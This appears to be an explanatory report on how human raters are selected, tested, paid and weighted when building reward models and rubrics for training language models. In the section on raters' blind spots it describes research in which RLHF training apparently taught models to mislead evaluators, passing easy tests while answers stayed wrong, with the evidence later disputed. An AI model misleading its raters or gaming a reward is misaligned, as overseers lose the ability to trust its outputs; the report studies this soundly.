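Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary imitation did use writers with a selective credential. Its trained readers came from leading creative writing programmes and had also written the human excerpts, for $75 each. The researchers chose them because they considered the degree a strong proxy for quality in both writing and judging.

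The writers and three AI models received the same instructions for imitating 50 award-winning authors, including 20 sample passages from each author. Their work made up 150 pairs of excerpts. The researchers then trained separate versions of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors for another 90 pairs. Readers judged which excerpt in each pair was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

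The researchers report their results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, its odds of winning are p/(1 - p), and the human excerpt's odds are (1 - p)/p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

odds ratio = (p/(1 - p))²

A ratio above 1 favours the AI. The percentages in this table are the corresponding values of p:

| Condition and question | Trained readers | General readers |
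|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: closer style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Instructions only: better writing | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Trained on the author's books: closer style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Trained on the author's books: better writing | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The ratios make the preferences look more extreme than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a ratio of 0.13 as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, but trained readers chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one.

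In the first condition, trained readers preferred work by people with similar training, but general readers didn't. If a company hired trained writers to produce demonstrations and people with similar training to check them, it might never discover that its users wanted something else.

In the second condition, the demonstrations came from the famous authors' books. For 29 of the 30 authors, readers chose the AI's imitation over the human one more than half the time. This shows how thoroughly a model can learn one writer's habits, although here the researchers wanted it to. The two conditions also used different sets of authors and models, which may explain part of the change.

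The study included no human writers without the credential, so it can't show whether graduates of these programmes write better demonstrations than, say, a self-taught novelist.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics of two to ten yes-or-no questions. Two people independently wrote questions based on the user's request, without seeing any answers to it, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Some questions covered things the user hadn't mentioned, such as whether a walking tour for elderly people includes rest breaks.

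During training, a language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the answer's score becomes its reward. A common formula is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives a weight of 5 to the correct dose, 3 to a warning about liver disease and 2 to plain language. An answer with the right dose in plain language, but no warning, scores 0.7. If the rubric's author forgot to mention alcohol, an answer that warns about it gets no extra credit.

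One rubric can affect many answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. The model went through the prompts five times, writing eight answers to each prompt every time. In total, it wrote roughly 12,800 answers, and checking them against the roughly 2,400 criteria took about 95,000 checks and cost about $12. A mistaken criterion would have affected about 40 answers, whereas a rater who misjudges one comparison affects one training example.

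Checking answers against a rubric may require less expertise than writing one. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts about as well as two experts applying the same criteria agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.59). A company could therefore reserve its experts for writing the criteria and leave most of the checking to a model.

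### Human and automatic rubrics

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could also write the rubrics. They had AI judges choose the better answer in each of 1,147 difficult pairs and measured how often their choices matched human preferences. GPT-5.1 matched them 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.9% with a human-written one. Across seven judges, switching from the judge's own rubric to a human-written one raised agreement by 22 to 28 percentage points.

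In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The model-written rubric rewarded a correct calculation, so it favoured an answer that had made up a rate of 3%. Noticing the missing rate requires careful thought about the question but doesn't require a finance degree.

The researchers deliberately chose pairs where length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. The study also compares people with models, not people with different credentials.

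Later work nearly closed the gap. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model propose criteria to explain the choices people had made between pairs of answers. A judge using these criteria scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% using the human rubrics. The difference was larger on safety questions, where it scored 83.8% with the model's criteria and 92.5% with the human rubrics.

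The criteria came from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, and many of its raters needed no relevant degree. So ordinary comparisons can contain much of what a good rubric needs, even if nobody writes it down. But RubricBench takes some of its pairs from the same source. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping examples, but the method may still have learned those raters' preferences.

Experts can also contribute indirectly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models on automatically written rubrics and tested them on health questions. The models did better when the rubric generator was given a good reference answer. This is some evidence that expert knowledge helps, but it doesn't show who has to supply it.

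Many other comparisons assume that the expert is right. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) reports that most papers assess an automatically generated rubric by comparing it with an expert's. In *Rubricon*, from the data vendor Handshake AI, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) report that their method's scores were 9% closer to those from expert rubrics than the best competing automatic method's scores were. This kind of test can't reveal that an expert left something out, because a model that added the missing criterion would look worse.

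Tkachenko and colleagues also trained a model on their rubrics, and it performed 4.5% better on health questions than one trained on a competitor's rubrics. This kind of test is more useful, but both sets of rubrics were generated automatically.

### Experts and their clients

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared the criteria that ten experts, ten lay users and five AI models wrote for judging AI answers. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, who wrote criteria for their own field. The lay users had seen a nutrition professional or had help with their learning. Everyone wrote criteria before seeing any answers, then revised or added to them after reading three.

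The dietitians used specific professional knowledge. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian set limits on added sugar and minimums for fibre and protein. On average, the dietitians wrote 1.2 criteria about diet safety before seeing the answers and 2.0 afterwards. The lay users wrote none at either stage.

Before seeing the nutrition answers, the lay users wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about visual formatting, while the dietitians wrote none. The lay users also wanted affordable food and plain language. The models' criteria mostly repeated the request in general terms.

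A degree requirement would hardly have distinguished the two groups. Nine of the ten lay users had degrees, and five people in each group had postgraduate ones. The groups differed in their training and experience in nutrition or teaching. A company that needs a rubric about Crohn's disease could gain a lot by asking for a dietitian, but little by asking for a master's degree in any subject.

Individual experts have habits too. For a question about Crohn's disease, one dietitian wanted answers to set a daily fluid goal in ounces by halving the person's weight in pounds. If that became a criterion, a model would lose marks for setting the goal in any other reasonable way. A second dietitian reviewing the criteria could catch this more reliably than hiring one with a more prestigious degree.

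Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's criteria led to better judgements or a better model. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of a rubric writer's credential. A good experiment would train one model on rubrics written by licensed dietitians and another on rubrics written by equally knowledgeable people without a licence. Other dietitians could then check the facts in the models' answers, and patients could judge whether the advice was usable.

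## How differences between raters reach the trained model

If graduates and crowdworkers label the same answers differently, the effect on a model depends mostly on whether the differences are random or lean in one direction. Random mistakes weaken what a reward model learns, but a company can compensate by buying more labels. If most raters make the same mistake, more labels only reinforce it in the reward model.

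### Random mistakes

Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, but each label has a chance ε of coming out the wrong way round, perhaps because someone misclicked or lost concentration. A label then favours A with probability:

p(1 - ε) + (1 - p)ε = ε + (1 - 2ε)p

If p is 0.75 and ε is 0.1, the recorded preference for A is 0.70. The signal is weaker, but A still wins. The last column of this table shows how many labels would establish A's lead as firmly as 100 labels with no flips:

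| Labels flipped | Recorded preference for A | Reward gap in A's favour | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | 100 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 | 175 |
| 20% | 65% | 0.62 | 337 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 | 800 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.20 | 3,300 |

Training takes about half as many labels when raters flip 10% of them as when they flip 20%. So the more accurate raters are worth hiring if they cost less than about 1.9 times as much per label, whether or not they have degrees.

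Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how errors in preference labels affect the trained model. They treated one model's preferences as correct, corrupted a chosen share of them, and trained a smaller model on the result. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the first model preferred the smaller model's answers after this training to its answers before. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong.

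The models were small and are now very old, but the pattern fits the table, where going from 30% to 40% flipped labels quadruples the number of labels needed. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise, including one in which mistakes were more likely when the answers were close in quality, and all three did similar harm. But none of them consistently favoured a particular kind of wrong answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes that raters share.

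Reward models also tolerate randomly flipped labels fairly well. Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four models on each. In 13 of the 16 cases, the reward model kept at least 90% of its best accuracy. The worst case kept 79%, which is less reassuring than it sounds because guessing, at 50% accuracy, would keep 71% of a best accuracy of 70%. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies.

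### Mistakes that most raters share

Suppose one answer is confident but wrong, the other is hesitant but correct, and 60% of raters prefer the wrong one. Taking a majority vote among more raters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer 0.41 higher, and more data only makes that estimate more precise.

Without an answer key, a company can't detect this problem from the labels. In the table above, randomly flipping 30% of the labels also produces a 60-40 split and a gap of 0.41, but in favour of the better answer.

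The last stage of training can turn this modest majority into near certainty. If training worked perfectly, it would change the odds of giving one answer instead of another like this, where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap/β)

If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a gap of 0.41 would make it give the higher-scoring answer about 98% of the time with β at 0.1, and about 69% with β at 0.5. Real training doesn't fully reach these percentages, but it can still turn a 60% majority among raters into a much larger majority in the model's answers.

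Selecting raters by credentials could plausibly reduce both random mistakes and mistakes caused by missing knowledge. But a degree is at best an indirect sign of care, and buying more labels is another way to reduce the effect of random mistakes. When raters lack knowledge, hiring people who have it can change which answer most labels favour. If 40% of crowdworkers and 80% of experts choose the correct answer, a mixed pool favours that answer once experts supply more than a quarter of the labels.

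This benefit depends on the experts knowing the relevant fact. Graduates of a famous university who know nothing about a drug may trust the confident answer as readily as anyone else. When a profession's training causes the mistake, as with the doctors who had learned an outdated dose, hiring more of its members makes the problem worse.

### When training exploits raters' blind spots

A model in training can also learn which mistakes raters tend to miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct, giving them up to three minutes per question and ten per program.

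After training, people approved of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. In one version of the question task, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. For programs, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

The researchers had screened these raters. The question raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the program raters were computing students with experience in Python. But the study didn't include a less qualified group for comparison, so it can't show whether the raters' backgrounds protected them.

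The programming task shows how a weakness shared by raters could enter the reward. In a pilot study, raters typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, although a correct program had to pass about 34 on average. This reward gives the model no incentive to handle the difficult cases. Giving raters more time or better testing tools might help more than replacing them with people from a higher-ranked university.

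These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argued that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In their version on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they describe this evidence as "not comprehensive", so the other experiments might still hold up. Training could plausibly teach models to mislead raters, but the original numbers are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

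### Models that outperform their raters

A capable model might also avoid some of its raters' mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak model in place of human raters. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the weak model. It performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 when they added a training term that rewarded confidence in its own answers.

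The results were much weaker for predicting human preferences, which is what a reward model does. On this task, the strong model usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on the original human labels.

Random mistakes have no pattern to copy, so a strong model can learn the rule behind the correct labels and ignore many of the mistakes, but it can learn a consistent mistake as a rule too. Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes may be especially easy to imitate, because models are trained on so much human writing. Models have since overtaken experts on many exam-style questions, so raters who know less than the model are now a common problem. The experiment gives some reason to worry less about careless raters, but not much about biased ones.

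### Two groups in one reward model

Sometimes two groups of raters disagree because they want different things, and neither is mistaken. A standard reward model still gives each answer one score for everybody.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's goals or knowledge. It proves that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

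Suppose 60% of raters are graduates who rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the rest rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, even though most raters prefer A to B. If the share of graduates rises above two-thirds, A comes first. A small change in recruitment can therefore change which answer wins, though it usually won't.

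The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much each rater cares. If 65% of raters slightly prefer a short answer and 35% badly need a warning that it leaves out, the short answer wins.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models often fail to give close scores to answers that divide raters, as they should in theory. On MultiPref comparisons where raters disagreed, the score gaps were much like those where raters agreed, even after training on every rater's label. This seems to differ from Shen and colleagues' result, where predictions moved towards 50%. One possible reason is that random flips affect all comparisons equally, while real disagreement is concentrated in certain comparisons that the reward model fails to recognise.

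Filtering out bad labels doesn't solve the problem of raters having different preferences. In *PrefMoE* (2026), the number of raters in simulated control tasks grew from 10 to 100 while the number of comparisons stayed the same. One existing method performed much worse as the pool became more varied. A method that filters out corrupted labels also got worse, because the raters' labels were uncorrupted but reflected different preferences. The paper's new method sends different patterns of preference to different parts of the model, and its performance barely changed.

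If graduates of similar universities want similar things, a single reward model may predict their choices more easily and score higher on a test made from those choices. This could make a pool selected by credentials look better than it is, because the higher score wouldn't show that the raters' judgements were more accurate or more useful to anyone else.

Another approach is to give each rater a separate weight. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the labels themselves to estimate how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 raters is. This raised the length-adjusted win rate of a model based on Llama-3-8B from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a test with an AI judge. So weighting raters differently improved the result without considering their degrees. But a method like this could also score a careful rater with unusual views as unreliable.

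### NVIDIA's reward models

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. The models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, while the best earlier reward models had scored 70.1% and 64.3%. Both benchmarks test whether a reward model can pick out the better answer, which is often the one without an error. At first glance, these results seem to support buying specialist labels.

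Much of this gain does not depend on the new raters. When the researchers trained the same starting model on an older NVIDIA dataset of general comparisons, it scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench. That training alone produced more than half of the improvement on RM-Bench and nearly half on JudgeBench.

The researchers also trained a reward model on each part of the new dataset:

| Training data | Entry requirement | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
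|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No comparable requirement | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | Work in software engineering | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | Fluency | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The model trained on ratings from people required to have a degree scored slightly higher on one test, and slightly lower on the other, than the model trained on the general group's ratings. It used about a quarter as many comparisons, which could be a sign of better labels. But the two groups rated answers to different questions, and science questions may be better training for tests full of mathematics and code. To separate these explanations, NVIDIA would need people without degrees to rate the same science answers.

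Leaving out one part of the data at a time gives a similar result. The reward model scored 77.1% and 70.3% without the science data, and 77.2% and 70.3% without the general data. Removing the data from raters who needed a degree therefore had almost the same effect as removing the data from those who didn't, although the general part was nearly four times as large.

The instructions given to raters can affect the reward model, as may have happened with the software engineers. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the model trained on their data scored 54.8%, compared with 59.5% for the general data and 66.7% for the science data. These percentages suggest there were only 42 questions, so the largest gap is about five questions. Wang and colleagues suggest the engineers' data scored lowest because they had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the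 tests measure only correctness. An engineer could therefore follow the instructions perfectly and still produce labels that lead to a low score on this test.

The reward model trained on feedback from raters chosen for fluency had the top RM-Bench score. It was also much less biased towards long answers. When the wrong answer was longer, its accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the English reward model's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. A different vendor recruited and managed these raters, and the prompts were different too, so fluency may not explain the difference.

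A reward model that scores higher doesn't necessarily produce a better language model either. Wang and colleagues used both reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 62.4 on the Arena Hard test before this training. The English reward model raised the score to 87.0. The one with the higher RM-Bench score raised it to only 69.8, while an older reward model raised it to 80.7.

### The missing training experiment

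The most direct test would be to train matched models on labels from people with and without a credential. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a language model or its reward model, although several studies come close.

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, trained classifiers to detect hate speech in 6,909 tweets that experts (feminist and anti-racism activists) and amateurs (crowdworkers) had labelled. The best classifiers had F1 scores of about 91 out of 100 with the experts' labels and 86 with the amateurs'.

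Each classifier was tested on its own group's labels, and the experts' test was easier. A baseline that apparently labeled every tweet harmless scored 77.8 on the experts' labels and 70.8 on the amateurs'. The classifiers beat this baseline by about 14 points with the experts' labels and 16 with the amateurs', so the apparent advantage of expert labels largely disappears. The experts were activists, whose expertise came from their work rather than a degree.

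The closest evidence on education comes from a study by Al Kuwatly and colleagues. Classifiers trained on labels from people with at most a high school education caught more personal attacks than those trained on labels from more educated people, with about as many false alarms. Mixing the groups' labels didn't help. Classifiers trained on mixed labels scored 0.85 on the mixed test, compared with 0.87 for those trained on the less educated group's labels. This is evidence that more education doesn't always produce better training data. But spotting personal attacks requires little specialist knowledge, so the result is a poor guide to rating medical or legal answers.

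A model trained on one group's labels doesn't always suit that group best. Lerner and colleagues trained classifiers on different demographic groups' judgements of fairness and found no clear tendency for a classifier to do best on the group that had labelled its training data.

Two studies of language models varied the raters but didn't isolate education. Ali and colleagues compared groups by gender, politics and ethnicity. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared models trained on PRISM data from a panel of 145 people and from the full pool of 1,394. They chose the panel by lottery, with quotas that matched the US population on seven characteristics, including education. GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers against principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write, and preferred the panel's model to the full pool's 61.8%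 of the time.

Another result in the study complicates this apparently strong support for a representative pool. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on everyone's ratings, weighting each person by their chance of being on the panel. They prove that this method's objective equals the panel method's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have done about as well, but it beat the full-pool model only 52.0% of the time. The panel model may have done better because of the particular 145 people drawn, or because training went through their smaller dataset about 20 times instead of twice. A shorter training run gave the same ranking, so the repetition probably isn't the whole explanation.

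The public dataset MultiPref would allow a more direct test, because it has labels from two experts and two crowdworkers for each comparison. Jha expects reward models to inherit the differences between these two groups, but calls this a conjecture and doesn't test it. *ResponseRank* trained reward models on MultiPref, but picked one of the four labels at random for each comparison, which mixed expert and crowdworker labels.

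A researcher could instead train three reward models on the same comparisons, one with an expert's labels, one with a second expert's, and one with a crowdworker's, then test them on new questions with known answers. If the two expert models differ from each other as much as they differ from the crowdworker model, the difference between experts and crowdworkers could easily be due to chance.

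## Selecting raters by tested performance

A company can also test raters on the task itself, before it hires them or while they work, and choose those who do well. In hiring research, work samples predicted performance much better than years of education did. When a company tests everyone anyway, paying extra for credentials is worthwhile only if the credentialed people who pass do better work than the others who pass.

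### Testing applicants

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) describes a process for screening people who judge summaries of documents. The screening started with 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each of whom had completed more than 1,000 tasks on the platform, with at least 99% approved.

After some training, the workers answered yes-or-no questions about three summaries, such as whether everything in a summary also appeared in the document. The last document included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick specific answers. Sixty-two people failed this check, so their near-perfect approval records were apparently weak evidence that they would read carefully. Another 112 gave more than one answer that differed from the researchers' answers. The remaining 26 could rate 40 more summaries, which took about an hour, and 12 finished.

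Finding these 12 people cost $514, or about $43 each. The cost was this low partly because the first test paid only about $2 an hour. If it had paid $7.50 an hour, as the second test did, finding each person would have cost about $107.

The screening greatly increased agreement. On a later task, agreement corrected for chance was 0.534 among the eight selected workers who finished it, compared with 0.080 among 276 workers who hadn't taken the tests. But on a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' ratings. The 95% confidence interval runs from -0.61 to 0.65, so the workers could have matched the experts fairly well or not at all, and it's unclear whether the screening selected accurate raters.

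A test also selects for the views of whoever marks it. For example, AlpacaFarm hired the applicants whose choices best matched those of five students. Suppose a company's test has 30 factual questions and 10 questions of taste. Two applicants each get 27 of the factual questions right, but the first matches the designers' taste on 8 questions and the second on only 3. With a pass mark of 32, the company hires only the first, although both did equally well on the factual questions. This is fine if the company wants raters to apply its own taste. Otherwise, it should mark only the factual questions.

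### Experience with the task

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people whether articles were written by a person or by AI. They began with five people of varied backgrounds. Four rarely or never used AI tools for writing and did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did well too.

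On the first 60 articles, the five experienced people correctly identified 92.7% of the AI-written ones and mislabeled about 3% of the human-written ones as AI. The other four identified 56.7% of the AI-written articles and mislabeled just over half of the human-written ones. Yet these four were still quite confident, averaging 4.03 on a five-point scale compared with 4.39 for the experienced group, so a recruiter would have learned very little by asking people how good they were at this.

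The experienced group's majority vote on whether AI had written an article was wrong for only one of 300 articles. The group had no special training and got no feedback on their answers, but they knew which words and sentence patterns AI models overuse. The other raters treated any fancy word as a sign of AI.

This is good evidence that a specific kind of experience can matter a lot, though nine people is a tiny sample and the groups may have differed in other ways. It also suggests a cheap way to recruit: test a varied group, find what the best performers have in common, and ask future applicants about it. Here the best performers shared a habit of using certain software, but in another case the common factor might be a degree.

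But a rater who does well with one model can do badly with another. One of the five caught between 87% and 100% of AI articles in the first three rounds. When the researchers switched to a newer model, this person caught 17%, and then none after they told the model to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The person had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and the new model used both. The other four kept the majority vote accurate. Companies often change their models, so they need to keep testing raters after hiring them.

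### Gold questions

Gold questions, whose answers the company already knows, are the most direct way to do this.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions need clear answers and must look like the rest of the work. If the answer is debatable, a wrong response may only reflect a different opinion. If raters can recognise the gold questions, they can put effort into only those.

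The researchers tested the second point on 90 raters from Prolific, who each compared nine pairs of answers for safety. Two of the nine were gold questions, and raters who got both right earned a bonus. The gold questions looked like all the others for half of the raters, but for the other half they included an instruction to pick a particular answer, as attention checks in surveys often do.

Raters who passed the disguised gold questions got 92.2% of the other questions right, while those who failed got 81.1%. With the obvious attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated good raters from bad ones slightly better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. This difference could easily be chance, since each version had only 45 raters, who each answered seven other questions.

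Two gold questions are also far too few to judge one person. This table shows how often two hypothetical raters would pass, if one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%:

| Gold questions | Correct answers needed | 90% rater passes | 70% rater passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% |
| 50 | 40 | 99% | 8% |

The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred comparisons. To find them, they suggest picking the comparisons for which a reward model's predictions are most certain, then having human experts check them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded human choice in more than 90% of the comparisons in the most certain tenth.

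Using a reward model to choose gold questions is inexpensive, but it mostly picks easy ones. Easy questions can catch a rater who isn't reading, but probably not one who reads carefully and knows nothing about drug doses. If the reward model learned a common mistake from earlier raters, the gold questions may even mark correct answers as wrong. To test subject knowledge, the company needs hard questions, and it may have to pay an expert to answer them.

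### Asking the same question twice

Many comparisons have no known answer, so companies also have experts recheck a sample of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) that this is surprisingly inefficient. They model a rater who pays attention to a share η of the questions and guesses on the rest. The company has to estimate η.

Suppose that on every question, 80% of careful people prefer the same answer. A careful rater and an expert would then agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A rater who guesses on a fifth of the questions would agree with the expert 64.4% of the time. These figures are so close that the expert would need to check about 1,900 answers to tell the two raters apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

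The researchers calculated the minimum number of checks any method would need, even if the checker knew how popular each answer was. On three of four real datasets, reducing errors to a reasonable level took at least 100 to 500 checks per rater. A rater might do 1,000 comparisons a week, so the experts would be redoing much of the work. The company could instead pay the experts to do the rating, but it would then need a way to check them.

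The alternative is to give raters some of the same questions twice and see whether they give the same answers. In the model:

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + (1 - δ)η/2

Here, δ measures how much an attentive rater's choices change. If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats their answer 95% of the time, compared with 86% for one who guesses on a fifth of the questions. The company could tell these two apart with about 110 repeated questions, without paying an expert. Repeating questions works better here because it compares each rater's answers with their own earlier ones, so differences in taste between raters don't matter.

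The main weakness of repeated questions is that a rater can be consistently wrong. Doctors who learned an outdated dose would pass, and so would someone who always picks the longer answer. A rater who always picks the first answer would also pass, unless the company swaps the order of the answers the second time. Repeated questions measure attention and stability, which are part of rating skill, but not knowledge.

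Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's questions, with at least 20 other questions in between so that raters don't remember their first answer. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch raters who answer almost at random but too few to catch the rater described above, who guesses on a fifth of the questions.

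Companies that test raters' consistency by repeating items should also choose those items carefully. One person in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. This may only show that people don't have real opinions about a chatbot's greetings, and the same person could rate medical advice very consistently.

### Removing inconsistent raters

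Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts about harm, but this result needs careful interpretation because no rater in the dataset saw the same prompt twice. The researchers instead measured how much each person's harm scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made little or no difference to the person's scores.

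This is a questionable measure of consistency. Suppose one prompt asks how to support a friend who self-harms and another asks for a method. A thoughtful rater might score them 5 and 95 for harm, which looks inconsistent. A rater who gives both 90 because they mention self-harm looks very consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, perhaps partly because some of them treated whole themes as harmful.

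The flips also don't show that the new verdicts are better. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts compared with using everyone, while using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. There is no answer key to show which verdicts are right. The researchers leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

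The results suggest that a company couldn't predict a rater's inconsistency from their background. Among 97 raters, the inconsistency ratio differed by only 0.008 for each step up in education, with a standard error of 0.009. Age, income and politics didn't predict it either. If the ratio captures anything useful about raters, a company would have to measure it directly, because a degree requirement wouldn't select for it.

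### Paying for good work

A company can also use these checks to set pay, which could make the same people work more carefully. Both 2025 papers by Liu and coauthors study this with a principal-agent model from economics, in which one side pays for effort it can't observe. In the model, the rater dislikes effort and risk, and chooses how carefully to work after seeing the pay scheme.

One scheme pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes enough checks, and the other raises pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. As the number of checks n grows, both get closer to the ideal in which the company can see effort directly. The loss relative to that ideal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss by about 58% with the bonus and 75% with proportional pay.

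The bonus does worse than proportional pay because raters adjust their effort to it. With more checks, careful raters can be more certain of passing, so they can relax until they are only just above the pass mark. They still risk losing the bonus, and the company has to pay them to accept that risk. Under proportional pay, any extra care still earns a little more. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues note that a bonus gives the company clearer control over how much effort people choose.

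These results are mathematical, and neither paper compares the two pay schemes on real raters. The models also represent a bad rating as a guess by someone who wasn't trying. A pharmacist could be persuaded to read an answer to the end by higher pay, but a rater who doesn't know the correct dose and has no way to look it up still wouldn't know it.

### Weighting raters by their record

Instead of dropping weaker raters, a company can give them less influence. If people make mistakes independently and each is right with probability p, the best weight for a vote between two answers is:

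weight = log(p/(1 - p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the first can outvote two of the second kind but not three. A rater who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero.

The company needs gold questions to estimate p well. Without them, it can only infer reliability from the ratings, usually from how well raters agree. Zhang, Mille and colleagues tried this on the untested workers, whose agreement had been 0.080. They used a statistical method called MACE, which gives each rater a competence score. Keeping the 19% of workers with scores above 0.5 raised agreement to 0.380. A stricter cutoff of 0.7 raised it to 0.754, but kept only 8% of the workers and left 12 of the 30 batches of work with no ratings.

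Filtering afterwards was also expensive because the researchers had already paid for the ratings they threw away. They estimated that MACE cost $175 for each worker it kept per batch, compared with $27 for each worker tested in advance.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the large project behind NVIDIA's older dataset excluded about half of all its ratings. Agreement about helpfulness was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the instructions, its vendor removed raters who were "untrusted" or often disagreed with others, and the team counted only the three closest ratings of each answer. Dropping the most disputed answers raised it to 0.791.

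Clearer instructions probably made the ratings better, but as with NVIDIA's newer dataset, part of the increase probably came simply from removing disagreement.

### Better tools for the same raters

The raters' working conditions can matter as much as who they are. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. The researchers added each set to the same starting data, trained a reward model, and averaged its scores across several benchmarks:

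| What the raters had | Average score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that comparison | 72.1 | 0.7 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and rules for checking | 74.2 | 2.1 |

An AI model wrote the descriptions and guidelines in the third row. In the last row, raters had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code. They could ask AI assistants for help but had to make the final judgement themselves.

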